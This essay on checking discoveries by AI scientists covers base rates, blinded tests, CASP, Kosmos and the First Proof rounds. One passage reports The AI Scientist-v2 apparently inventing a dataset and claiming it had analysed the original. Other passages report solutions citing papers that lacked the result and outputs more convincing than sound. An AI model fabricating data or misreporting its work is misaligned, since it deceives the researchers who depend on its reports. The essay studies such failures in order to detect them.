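# How to check scientific discoveries made by AI when its developers cannot tell whether they are right

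## Why developers often cannot judge what their AI has found

An AI scientist is a system of AI models that carries out several steps of research itself, such as forming hypotheses, analysing data and writing up results. Most combine several large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes several of these systems, including Robin (from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse), The AI Scientist (from the Japanese company Sakana AI) and Carl (from the Autoscience Institute). In 2025, Carl wrote four papers for an AI conference, with varying amounts of human help. Reviewers accepted three of them without knowing what had written them.

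An AI scientist's report may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, so it should be checked one claim at a time. A claim is a statement that can turn out true or false by itself. "This compound slows the growth of these cells at this dose" is a claim, but "This compound is promising" is not, because no observation would contradict it. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, sets the same standard for a hypothesis, which must be precise enough to test and perhaps prove wrong. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside evaluation of the AI scientist Kosmos, likewise treats the system's outputs as preliminary hypotheses.

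A researcher who finds something by hand usually knows the field, chose the question and followed every step, and so is well placed to notice when something is off. The developers of an AI scientist may have none of these advantages. Four things can stand in their way:

- They may have no expertise in the field. FutureHouse's Robin picked out of the medical literature a candidate drug for a condition that causes loss of sight, and knowing how to build Robin does not teach anyone how to judge such a drug.
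- Nobody may know the answer. Critics of Aristarchus, who in antiquity had the Earth circling the Sun, objected that the stars ought then to shift their apparent positions, and as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts, nobody managed to measure that shift until 1838.
- There may be too many results. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, describe programs that turn out formulas for a dataset much faster than specialists can separate the meaningful ones from those that merely fit.
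- The result may be too long or too opaque for anyone to follow, a difficulty that hangs over the machine-written proofs on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the Riemann zeta function that OpenAI announced in 2026.

Developers can overcome some of these obstacles by paying for expertise. They can hire an ophthalmologist, or, if they have ten thousand results, pay specialists to check a random hundred. This gives an estimate of how many of the rest are sound, though not of which ones. But no specialist can supply an answer that nobody knows yet. Astronomers once explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. They explained the irregular orbit of Mercury in the same way, by positing a planet they called Vulcan. An expert who judged the two arguments only by their form would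 have accepted both, but Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

Developers who cannot check a result may judge it by how good it looks, which *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) warns against. The paper distinguishes whether a research output achieves what it is supposed to achieve from whether it convinces its evaluators, who can directly observe only that they are convinced. Language models can produce work that is much more convincing than it is sound because, as Cornelio and colleagues point out, training with human feedback rewards outputs that appear correct to the people rating them. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment in which reviewers mistook about a third of the scientific abstracts written by an early version of ChatGPT for genuine ones, and later models write better.

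### Not knowing as a safeguard

Scientists also avoid knowing the answer on purpose, so that they cannot push a result towards it. In a blinded test, the people or systems whose knowledge could bias the result do not learn the answer until the output is final. Reformers want police to follow the same principle when they show a witness a row of photographs, because an officer who knows which one is the suspect can steer the witness without meaning to. A developer who knows the right answer can steer an AI scientist just as unwittingly, by rewording the prompt after a poor run, stopping once the output looks right, or choosing which of twenty runs to report.

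Neither a developer who lacks expertise nor a developer in a blinded test can tell whether the AI's output is right. In a blinded test, however, someone outside the test already has the answer, withholds it from the system and the people running it, and scores the output once it is final. When developers can't judge the output only because they don't know the subject, nobody scores it, and an error goes unnoticed.

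In a study reported by Undark, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana's first system, a task on data to which they had deliberately added noise. The system reported an accuracy of 95 percent, and sometimes 100 percent. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had added the noise themselves. It seems the system had sometimes made up a dataset, run the analysis on that, and stated in its report that it had used the original. A team that did not know about the noise would have had little reason to doubt the score.

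Developers can also bias their results without knowing which outputs are right, because they can still tell which is the most striking. Suppose they run the system fifty times and publish the most striking output. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that this selection alone makes a false result more likely to look convincing.

### How reliable is the system, and is this claim true?

Any check on an AI scientist's work tests either how reliable the system is or whether a particular claim is true, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. Reliability is the proportion of the system's claims that are right. Developers can measure it without understanding a single result, provided that somebody can score enough of the claims. But if a system is right nine times in ten, developers cannot tell from its record which claims are wrong. Confirming one claim also reveals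 little about whether the next is true.

Testing an AI system helps to estimate the base rate, which is the share of unchecked claims of a given kind that are true. Checking a particular claim then raises or lowers its probability from that base rate. This way of combining the two comes from medicine, where doctors have to work out how likely a disease is after a positive test. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the method famous by applying it to published research.

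Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of true claims that a check passes, and *f* the false-pass rate, which is the share of false claims that the check lets through. Among the claims that pass, the share of true ones is

*b* × *t* ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose an AI scientist produces 1,000 claims, 5% of which are true, and a check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Then 45 of the 50 true claims pass, along with 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 32% of the claims that pass are true. If the check passed only 1% of false claims, nine or ten would get through, and the share of passing claims that are true would rise to about 83%. Passing more of the true claims barely raises this share. If the check passed all 50 but still passed 10% of the false ones, 50 of the 145 passing claims would be true, or 34%.

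The table gives the share of passing claims that are true at several base rates. In every case, the check passes 90% of true claims.

| Base rate | False-pass rate 10% | False-pass rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

Odds make the same calculation easy to do in one's head. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that a claim is true. The likelihood ratio of a pass is *t* ÷ *f*, which is how many times more likely the check is to pass a true claim than a false one. Multiplying the odds before the check by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 19, which is 32% again. With a false-pass rate of 1%, the ratio is 90 and the odds become 90 to 19, or 83%.

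*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005), a letter replying to Ioannidis, recommends this form and applies it to an ordinary study. The study has a 0.05 chance of reporting an effect where none exists (its significance threshold, α) and a 0.2 chance of missing a real one (β). The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore (1 − β) ÷ α = 16. If the prior odds are worse than 1 to 16, the hypothesis is still more likely false than true after a positive result. The imaginary AI scientist's odds of 1 to 19 are slightly worse than that.

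The ratio of 16 applies to a study without bias. If researchers report a share *u* of otherwise negative analyses as positive, the ratio becomes (1 − β(1 − *u*)) ÷ (α(1 − *u*) + *u*). A modest *u* of 0.1 lowers it from 16 to about 5.7.

Likelihood ratios multiply if the checks make their mistakes independently. Two independent checks with a ratio of 9 each turn odds of 1 to 19 into 81 to 19, so 81% of the claims that pass both are true. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both checks are language models that tend to miss the same errors, the 95 false claims that passed one may well pass the other, leaving the share of true claims near 32%. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that a grader that sees only the finished output cannot supply information about the world that the original data lacked.

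The base rate of true claims is the least certain number here. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six (under 4%) had replicated consistently, although some real links probably failed because the studies were too small to detect them. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, accept that false claims are more common than many suspect. But they find Ioannidis's proof that most findings are false partly circular, because his model allows no study to provide more than modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) also reports complaints that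 his assumptions were too pessimistic.

These objections concern the numbers that go into Bayes' theorem, and nobody in the dispute rejects the theorem itself. Anyone who applies it to an AI scientist has to estimate the base rate of true claims among surprising claims, because those are the ones worth checking. A system that mostly restates textbook biology will have a high base rate overall but may have a very low one for its surprising claims.

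### Evidence that played no part in forming the claim

A check's false-pass rate depends heavily on how the claim was produced. If an AI scientist searches a dataset for patterns and reports one it found, the claim will always fit that dataset. Testing it against the same data is then nearly worthless, because a false claim is about as likely to pass as a true one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

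Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate how often a system would report a false positive if it tried *m* independent analyses and reported the best. If each analysis has a probability γ of giving a positive result when there is nothing to find, the probability of at least one positive result is 1 − (1 − γ)^*m*. With γ at 5% and 20 analyses, this is 64%. Even if a true claim were certain to pass, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6, but a reader who saw only the reported analysis might assume it was 16.

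Philosophers of science know this problem as prediction versus accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls evidence use-novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the evidence was already known. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published general relativity, but the anomaly counted strongly in the theory's favour because he had not used it to construct the theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, takes this to show that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theory had to be adjusted to fit it, and that the date of the fact's discovery is irrelevant.

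Worrall holds that data can still be evidence after a theorist has used them. In his main example, a nineteenth-century physicist accepts that light is a wave but does not know the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. She sends the light through two slits a distance *d* apart, measures the distance *X* from the central fringe to the next one on a screen at distance *D*, and calculates the wavelength as *dX* ÷ √(*X*² + *D*²). If light is a wave, her measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength. It is no evidence that light is a wave, because any spacing she measured would have given her some wavelength. Much the same is true of a formula that an AI scientist has fitted to data. The data support the fitted numbers if the form of the equation is right, but support for the form has to come from data beyond those needed to set the numbers.

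Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, thinks that even this emphasizes the wrong thing. Her criterion is severity. A test of a claim is severe to the extent that the claim would probably fail it if the claim were false. Using data to form a claim often prevents the same data from testing it severely, but not always. After the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all of them after the first news reports, and their claims carried little weight. Yet investigators found an identification number on a piece of the truck's chassis, used it to trace the man who had rented the truck, and rightly treated the same piece of steel as strong evidence against him. Mayo's simplest case is the average test score of the students in her class. She calculates it from their scores, and those same scores are the best possible evidence for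 it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a study in which investigators compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many pairs, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance. The class average and the correlations both came from the data that supported them, but the method that produced the correlations could more easily have produced a false claim.

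Worrall replies that it is odd to call the class average a hypothesis, since the scores settle it completely. For checking an AI scientist, Mayo's criterion has the practical advantage of being measurable. One can measure the false-pass rate, which is how often the whole procedure, including the search, would produce an equally good result if there were nothing to find. A likelihood ratio calculated for the final claim alone leaves out the search, so Kamitani and Shirakawa want researchers to report the number of analyses they tried alongside the ratio.

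John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientific thinkers should be impressed when a prediction comes true. John Maynard Keynes's explanation was that somebody who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has other grounds for it, and those grounds justify the extra confidence. In the terms used above, Keynes held that predicted hypotheses tend to start with better odds, but that the timing adds nothing to the likelihood ratio, so a mere guess gains nothing from having been made in advance.

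Patrick Maher's thought experiment from the 1980s supports the opposite view, that it matters whether the theory came before the evidence. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The two now hold the same theory on the same evidence, but almost everyone would bet with the second person on the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so that person very probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange argued that if the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, the second person's advantage more or less disappears, because anybody can see the pattern and continue it. Worrall reconsidered Maher's case in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* and still found no scientifically significant way in which the order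 of theory and evidence counts.

The objection seems right but incomplete. A date is not evidence in itself, and Maher's predictor earns trust because the successes are evidence about a method that nobody can inspect. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give a useful account of when prediction matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. It makes no difference which of two theories predicted the data if one can examine both and compare directly how well each balances fit against simplicity. But when one cannot see the theories or does not know how their authors arrived at them, successful prediction is a reason to think that the author did not tailor the theory to accidents in the data.

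Developers who cannot judge what their system has found often cannot establish which data went into the claim either, because the underlying models learned from more text than anyone has read. Timing can then help, because the system cannot have used an observation that did not exist when it stated its claim. This guarantee covers only the side that made the claim. Mayo opens her chapter with the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that in a true prediction the theorist does not know the experimental result, but the experimenter does know what the theorist predicted.

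## Testing the system against answers that others hold

Developers who know nothing about protein chemistry or topology can measure how often their system is right if someone else knows the answers and withholds them until the system's output is final. Structural biologists have tested prediction programs this way since 1994, and in February 2026 a group of mathematicians began a series of similar tests for language models.

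### The steps of a blinded test

1. Find a question that somebody has answered but not published. A lemma from an unfinished paper will do, or a measurement that a laboratory has made and not yet released. A second expert should check the answer before the test.
2. Seal the answer, so that nobody can read it early or change it later.
3. Write down the exact prompt, the data that the system will get, the number of runs and the scoring rule, and date this plan.
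4. Run the system as planned, and keep a record of every run, including those that crash.
5. Freeze the output by depositing a copy with someone outside the developers' team.
6. Remove the system's name, and give the output and the withheld answer to a scorer who does not know who or what wrote the output.
7. When the scores are final, publish the answer, the outputs, the scores and the names.

The simplest way to seal an answer is to give it to a custodian, such as a journal editor, who releases it on an agreed date, but everyone then has to trust the custodian. With encryption, the answer holder can post the answer publicly as an unreadable file and release the key later. A third option is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different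 string. The answer holder can publish the hash today and the file next month, and anyone can check that the file has not changed.

A short answer can be guessed from its hash. If the answer is the name of one human gene, an outsider can hash all 20,000 or so names in under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. An answer holder could still reveal the result by mentioning it at a conference.

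The scoring rule needs the most thought because it largely determines the false-pass rate, which here means the chance that a system will pass without having worked anything out. A system that guesses will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and a fifth of the time when naming the most influential of five variables, but it will rarely get a number right to four digits. The rule should also cover answers that are partly right, and correct answers that differ from the withheld one.

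### What each participant must not know

The test measures memory if the system repeats an answer it has already seen. The answer may have been in its training text, a web search during the run may turn it up, or the question may reveal it. This doubt also applies to one AI system's widely publicised match with unpublished work on gene transfer between bacteria.

Developers who know the answer can steer the result when they prepare the data, as well as when they write the prompt or choose which run to report. Someone who knows which gene matters may drop a few noisy samples and pick the normalisation that makes that gene stand out, and regard this as routine data cleaning.

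The answer holder should seal the answer before seeing any of the system's output. Scientific conclusions are often loose enough to reinterpret, and an answer holder who has read the system's report may decide that the manuscript meant the same thing all along. The answer holder also should not know how well the system does on similar questions, because they could then choose one it will probably get right or one it will probably get wrong, depending on whether they want it to succeed.

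Scorers who know which system wrote an answer may score it more generously or more harshly, particularly when the match is a matter of judgement. Using a language model as the scorer doesn't remove the problem. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, the research questions of 45 recent materials-science papers and asked them to predict the conclusions. GPT-5 also extracted the true conclusions from the papers, split them into separate claims and judged how well each prediction matched them. To reduce bias, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite every prediction so that differences in phrasing would not favour any model, and they scored each pair of claims in both orders. GPT-5 finished level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer-generation model. This may be a fair result, but GPT-5 could also have scored well because it interpreted the papers in the same way when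 predicting as when judging.

### Protein structures: CASP and CAPRI

The longest-running test of this kind is CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and laboratories can determine its sequence much more easily than its shape. Every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just worked out or soon will, but have not made public. The organisers send entrants only the sequences. Programs that run unattended have about three days to return a predicted shape, and teams of people have about three weeks. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, knowing each team only by a number. If a structure becomes public before the deadline, the organisers can cancel that target.

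CASP's main score, GDT_TS, involves little judgement. A program lays the predicted shape over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% would score about 84. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, has said that a prediction competes with an experiment at a score of around 90.

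DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in the fourteenth round, in 2020, as team 427. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest class of targets, for which databases held no similar structure to copy from. The predictions were so good that the organisers worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, could test for this with a protein from an archaeon, a single-celled organism. His laboratory had tried and failed for ten years to work out the protein's shape, so there was no known structure to copy. Using AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of its old X-ray data in about half an hour. In all, the organisers passed AlphaFold's predictions for seven unsolved proteins to the laboratories working on them, which then solved four of them.

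AlphaFold's success in 2020 was mostly with single proteins of the kind whose structures laboratories were then solving, so it did not show how well such programs would handle other molecules. The most recent round with results, the sixteenth, reported in December 2024. The leading programs got nearly all single protein domains right but were much less reliable on RNA and on antibodies bound to their targets.

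A related project, CAPRI (Critical Assessment of Predicted Interactions), has used the same scheme since 2001 to test predictions of how proteins fit together. Laboratories share the structure of a protein complex in confidence before they publish it, and a round starts when a suitable complex becomes available. The two projects have also run joint rounds since 2014. CAPRI's assessors grade each prediction as incorrect, acceptable, medium or high, based on how many of the true contacts between the proteins it reproduces and how far its parts are from their true positions.

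CAPRI lets a team submit several predictions for each target, which makes a lucky success more likely. A team that makes ten independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of being acceptable, has a 65% chance of getting at least one acceptable prediction. An AI scientist that lists ten hypotheses can likewise match the withheld answer by luck.

### Kosmos and three earlier studies

Entrants in CASP predict a shape, which a program can score. An AI scientist usually produces an argument about what some data mean, which is harder to compare with a withheld answer. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tried such a comparison with the AI scientist of the same name, built by Edison Scientific. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and it spends up to twelve hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. Outside scientists judged 79.4% of a sample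 of its statements accurate. To test whether it could also reach whole conclusions that people had already reached, the researchers gave it the data from three earlier studies.

The first dataset came from a then-unpublished study of mouse brains. The researchers had put mice into a cool, torpor-like state by switching on certain neurons that regulate body temperature. Mice that cooled down suffered smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, while mice with the same neurons switched on but kept warm did not benefit. To find out why, the researchers had measured small molecules in the brains of 17 mice. Kosmos received these measurements and had to identify the metabolic changes that might explain the protection. It concluded that the metabolism of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had changed the most. Some of the raw materials for nucleotides had become scarcer and some finished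 nucleotides more plentiful, which suggested that the cells were making nucleotides from recycled parts to save energy. The researchers had come to the same conclusion.

Nine of the fifteen molecules at the top of Kosmos's list were also in the authors' top fifteen. For the top fifteen, the sizes of the changes agreed with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows only that Kosmos read the file correctly and did the arithmetic, because the size of a change is essentially one group's average compared with another's, and two people who calculate it from the same file should get the same result. The overlap of nine molecules is better evidence because it depends on how each side ranked them. The shared explanation is the strongest evidence of the three.

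Even the explanation was easier to find than it would have been in the laboratory, because Kosmos's objective stated that cooling protected the brain and that the reason lay in metabolism. Its file contained data on the polar molecules, a group that includes nucleotides, whereas the original study had also found changes in fat metabolism. Kosmos then went further than the original researchers and argued that the cells were not making new nucleotides from scratch. As Mitchener and colleagues concede, the data cannot establish this, because the measurements show the amount of each molecule at one moment, not how fast the cells were making it.

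For the second test, Kosmos received data on perovskite solar cells, whose efficiency depends heavily on how they are made. A preprint (a paper posted before peer review) had ranked the effects of temperature, humidity and solvent vapour during two stages of production. Like the preprint, Kosmos found that humidity during the heating stage mattered most and that the cells failed above a certain level of humidity. A random guess among the five variables Kosmos ranked would have been right a fifth of the time, but the threshold is harder to guess. Kosmos also reported that the current fell steadily as the vapour pressure of one solvent rose. The preprint had not mentioned this pattern, but its authors later confirmed it.

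The third study compared maps of neurons from five species, in eight datasets. The researchers found that the number of partners per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, and that the number of connections grows as a power of the neuron's length. They suggested that both patterns come from growth by multiplication. Kosmos reached all three conclusions. But the preprint appeared in February 2025, early enough that Kosmos's language models may have learned from it, and its search tool could also have found it. Mitchener and colleagues report that the search tool did not open the preprint. They also repeated the run with models trained before the preprint appeared, and again found the lognormal and power-law patterns.

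The numerical agreement in this third case was loose. The correlation between Kosmos's fitted averages and the published ones was 0.77 for connections and 0.46 for partners, after the researchers excluded two datasets from each comparison because the fitting software returned impossible values. Those exclusions may well have been reasonable, but a scoring rule should settle such decisions before anyone sees the output.

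None of the three tests followed the full procedure. Several of the scientists who supplied data also co-authored the Kosmos paper, helped design the case studies and evaluated the system's findings, so they knew the answer and knew that the findings came from Kosmos. The paper also mentions preliminary runs on the mouse-brain data and two other datasets, but does not show them. Their emphases and results varied with how people had prepared the data. The three matches are good evidence that Kosmos can turn a well-prepared dataset into the conclusion a specialist would draw, but they don't show how often it does so.

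### First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure that frequency, although their first attempt, *First Proof*, was deliberately informal. They published ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each, and none of the proofs had appeared online or in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system, and released the answers on 13 February 2026. While choosing the ten, they had tried about twenty questions on models from Google and OpenAI, with data sharing for training switched off. They knew that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

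OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions as the deadline passed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. According to Scientific American, mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of these six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published a week after the answers, OpenAI conceded that its proof for problem 2 was probably wrong and said that at least five proofs were likely correct. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later credited OpenAI with five correct proofs and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia with six, though experts disputed one of Aletheia's.

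OpenAI's staff had picked out the good proofs fairly well, since five of the six they believed in held up. But the model had help in reaching its score of five out of ten. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked fruitful and, after hearing from experts, asked it to expand parts of proofs. They also used several versions of a model still in training, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

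For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a procedure that comes close to the full list of steps:

- Contributors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that retained no data. An expert checked each human proof, and the contributors wrote down in advance what was new in their argument and how hard they thought the problem was.
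- The organisers accepted only systems that anyone could use or rebuild. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem, without human help, on computers that the organisers controlled.
- They gave each solution the name of an animal, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. Two or three expert referees then graded each one.

The organisers gave referees a test for separating small errors from serious ones. A solution needed only minor revision if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. Solutions in the top two grades passed.

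Four systems took part, and at least one solved seven of the ten problems. The referees' reports show why a correct final answer would not have been enough. Many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail but gave little on the hardest one, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the result. Experts can also recognise a correct proof that differs from the withheld one. On a problem about random processes, one system found a valid approach that the human authors had not used. On another, in probability, a system missed the central connection in the human solution but proved a new family of cases, and all three referees passed its solution.

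The referees were blinded to which system had written a solution, but they knew that it came from an AI. Mixing in proofs by people would have hidden that too. At least one person who held an answer also seems to have scored solutions, since a referee for Richard Schwartz's problem on a version of the Möbius band complained that a solution did not cite the referee's own paper.

The third round took place in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, three from independent teams and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. Thirty reviewers graded anonymised solutions. Wrong answers lost points for the first time, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that combines several commercial models, solved nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven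 for $36, and a system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none.

| Round | Who ran the systems | Who graded | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Participants | Informal discussion | OpenAI's internal model about 5, Aletheia about 6 |
| May–June 2026 | Organisers | About 30 referees, blinded | ProofCouncil 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 5 |
| October 2026 | Organisers | 30 referees, blinded | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, Kimi K3 system 0 |

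The problems and the maximum length of the human proofs changed between rounds, so the rise from seven to nine is only a rough measure of progress. The penalty for wrong answers is useful because it gives a system a reason to decline some questions. When a system answers every question, its score is the share of questions it can solve. When it can decline, developers can also measure what share of the answers it chooses to give are right. They need that share as a base rate for judging its unchecked claims.

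### Scoring the evidence when the answer stays hidden

*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026), released in September by a group called TruthInsight-AI, tries to test AI agents without expert graders, because thirty experts meeting for two days cannot grade thousands of outputs. The group took 40 peer-reviewed studies from ten fields and checked that each study's data could yield at least two of its main results. It then gave the agents the data from each study and a neutral research goal, but not the study's methods or conclusions.

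The test uses a language model with a fixed list of 29 items to judge how well an agent has supported its claims. Unlike CASP, it does not reward the agent for reaching the same conclusion as the study. An agent can therefore get credit for true findings that the original authors missed, or for a well-supported report that there is nothing to find. The group compared four agents running on the same underlying model. Their total scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank them.

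The agents scored well on making their evidence traceable (about 35 of 45 points) and on novelty (8 or 9 of 10). They scored poorly on testing their claims against controls (about 2 of 15) and on checking that a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis (1 or 2 of 15). They almost never tested a claim on a second dataset. When an agent skips these steps, both it and its developers have little means of telling a real effect from an artefact.

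A high total, however, would not show that an agent's claims were true, because a false claim can also be backed by controls and robustness checks. The group claims only that its procedure hides the answers, since the studies date from 2018 to 2024 and it cannot guarantee that they were absent from the underlying model's training data. It leaves repeated runs and tests of other underlying models to future work, so the scores do not show how much an agent's results vary from one run to the next.

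### When the withheld answer is wrong

A withheld answer can itself be wrong, because people make mistakes. Researchers at Yale re-examined 250 answers to physics questions that a test had marked wrong, and found real physics errors in only 12 of them. The original marks made the system look far worse at physics than it was.

Errors in the withheld answers matter more as systems improve. Suppose that 5% of these answers are wrong, and that the system's own mistakes never match them. A system that is right 60% of the time will score 57%, and only 7% of the answers marked wrong will be right. A system that is right 95% of the time will score about 90%, and nearly half of its supposed mistakes will be correct answers marked wrong because the withheld answers were wrong.

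Re-examining only the answers marked wrong biases the score, because it can raise the score but never lower it. Some answers marked right will be wrong, either because the scorer was generous or because the system and the answer holder made the same mistake. It is fairer to re-examine all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. An expert should see the two answers side by side without knowing which is the system's.

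Shared mistakes are especially likely when both sides use the same data. If the laboratory in the mouse-brain study had mislabelled a batch of samples, Kosmos and the original authors would have drawn the same false conclusion, and Kosmos would have passed the test. A match in that study is evidence that Kosmos analyses data as a competent specialist would, but it would take another experiment to check whether the cooled brains really recycle their nucleotides.

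The Kosmos paper also describes a case in which Kosmos used a formal statistical test to compare the rescaled distributions for different species and concluded that they differed. Mitchener and colleagues call this an error because the curves visibly fall on top of one another, as they do in the preprint. But the test checks whether two samples come from exactly the same distribution, and in large samples it will detect differences too small to see on a graph. Kosmos may have correctly answered a less interesting question. Scorers who treat the human conclusion as the standard will tend to count such cases against the system.

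### What a handful of successes can establish

Of the three Kosmos reproductions, the mouse-brain and solar-cell studies were clean tests, because their findings were either unpublished or newer than the models' training data. Kosmos succeeded in both, but by the usual standard of 95% confidence, two successes out of two rule out only success rates below about 22%. A system that succeeds with probability *p* each time will succeed twice running with probability *p*², which is at least 5% for any *p* above √0.05, or about 22%.

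At 95% confidence, *n* successes out of *n* rule out success rates below 0.05^(1/*n*). Five out of five gives a lower bound of 55%, and ten out of ten gives 74%. To show that its system is right at least 95% of the time, a team needs 59 successes without a failure. For the latest round of First Proof, a similar calculation gives lower bounds of 61% for ProofCouncil, which got nine out of ten, and 39% for GPT-6 Astra, which got seven. The calculation assumes that the problems are a random sample of some larger class, which ten hand-picked problems are not.

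Unreported runs weaken the evidence further. If a team tried five studies and published the two that worked, the lower bound falls from 22% to 8%. Repeated attempts at a single question have a similar effect. A system that solves a problem in one run out of five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, and a reader who sees only the successful run cannot tell that system from one that always succeeds. This is why the number of runs belongs in the dated plan, and why First Proof's organisers allowed one attempt.

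### From solved questions to open ones

Developers test their system on questions with known answers because they want to trust it on open questions, where there are reasons to expect it to do worse. Somebody has already solved the test questions, so existing methods are enough to solve them, and First Proof also requires that each proof be short. A test question may also give away something about its answer. Unlike a scientist with a new dataset, an agent in TruthInsightBench can assume that its data contain something worth finding, because the group that built the benchmark excluded studies whose main results it could not recover.

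AI systems probably also do better on problems that resemble published work. After the second round of First Proof, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Nature that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder than the others but tended to be further from the existing literature. Three of the four systems solved Schwartz's problem by adapting his published proof of a related theorem. Anyone hoping to use an AI scientist at the edge of a field should give little weight to such successes.

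GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof in October 2026, but success rates on open problems are much lower. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (under 3%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them, also about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the total.

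These percentages come from different systems and different kinds of problem, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of a question being open. Generations of mathematicians have failed to solve some problems on Erdős's list, while other problems may have stayed open because few people tried them. First Proof's problems are not a fair sample of solved questions either. In the second round, contributors first tried their problems on several commercial models, which solved none of the ten that the organisers kept. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample would be.

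A low success rate on open problems does not necessarily mean that a system's answers are unreliable. A system could solve 6% of open problems, decline the rest, and so be right every time it answers. One that solves 70% of test problems and answers the rest incorrectly, instead of declining, is wrong in 30% of its answers. Developers care most about whether the share of a system's answers that are correct stays the same on harder questions. Tests on solved questions cannot settle this, because a system may be more likely to answer incorrectly instead of declining when a problem is beyond its ability.

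AlphaFold's record gives some reason to think that a system that does well on known answers will also do well on unknown ones. It had done well on structures that laboratories had already solved, and it then helped them solve four of the seven that they had been unable to finish. The unsolved proteins were the same kind of object as the solved ones and obeyed the same physics, but the laboratories had had more trouble with them. The inference is weaker when open questions differ in kind from solved ones, as they may in mathematics.

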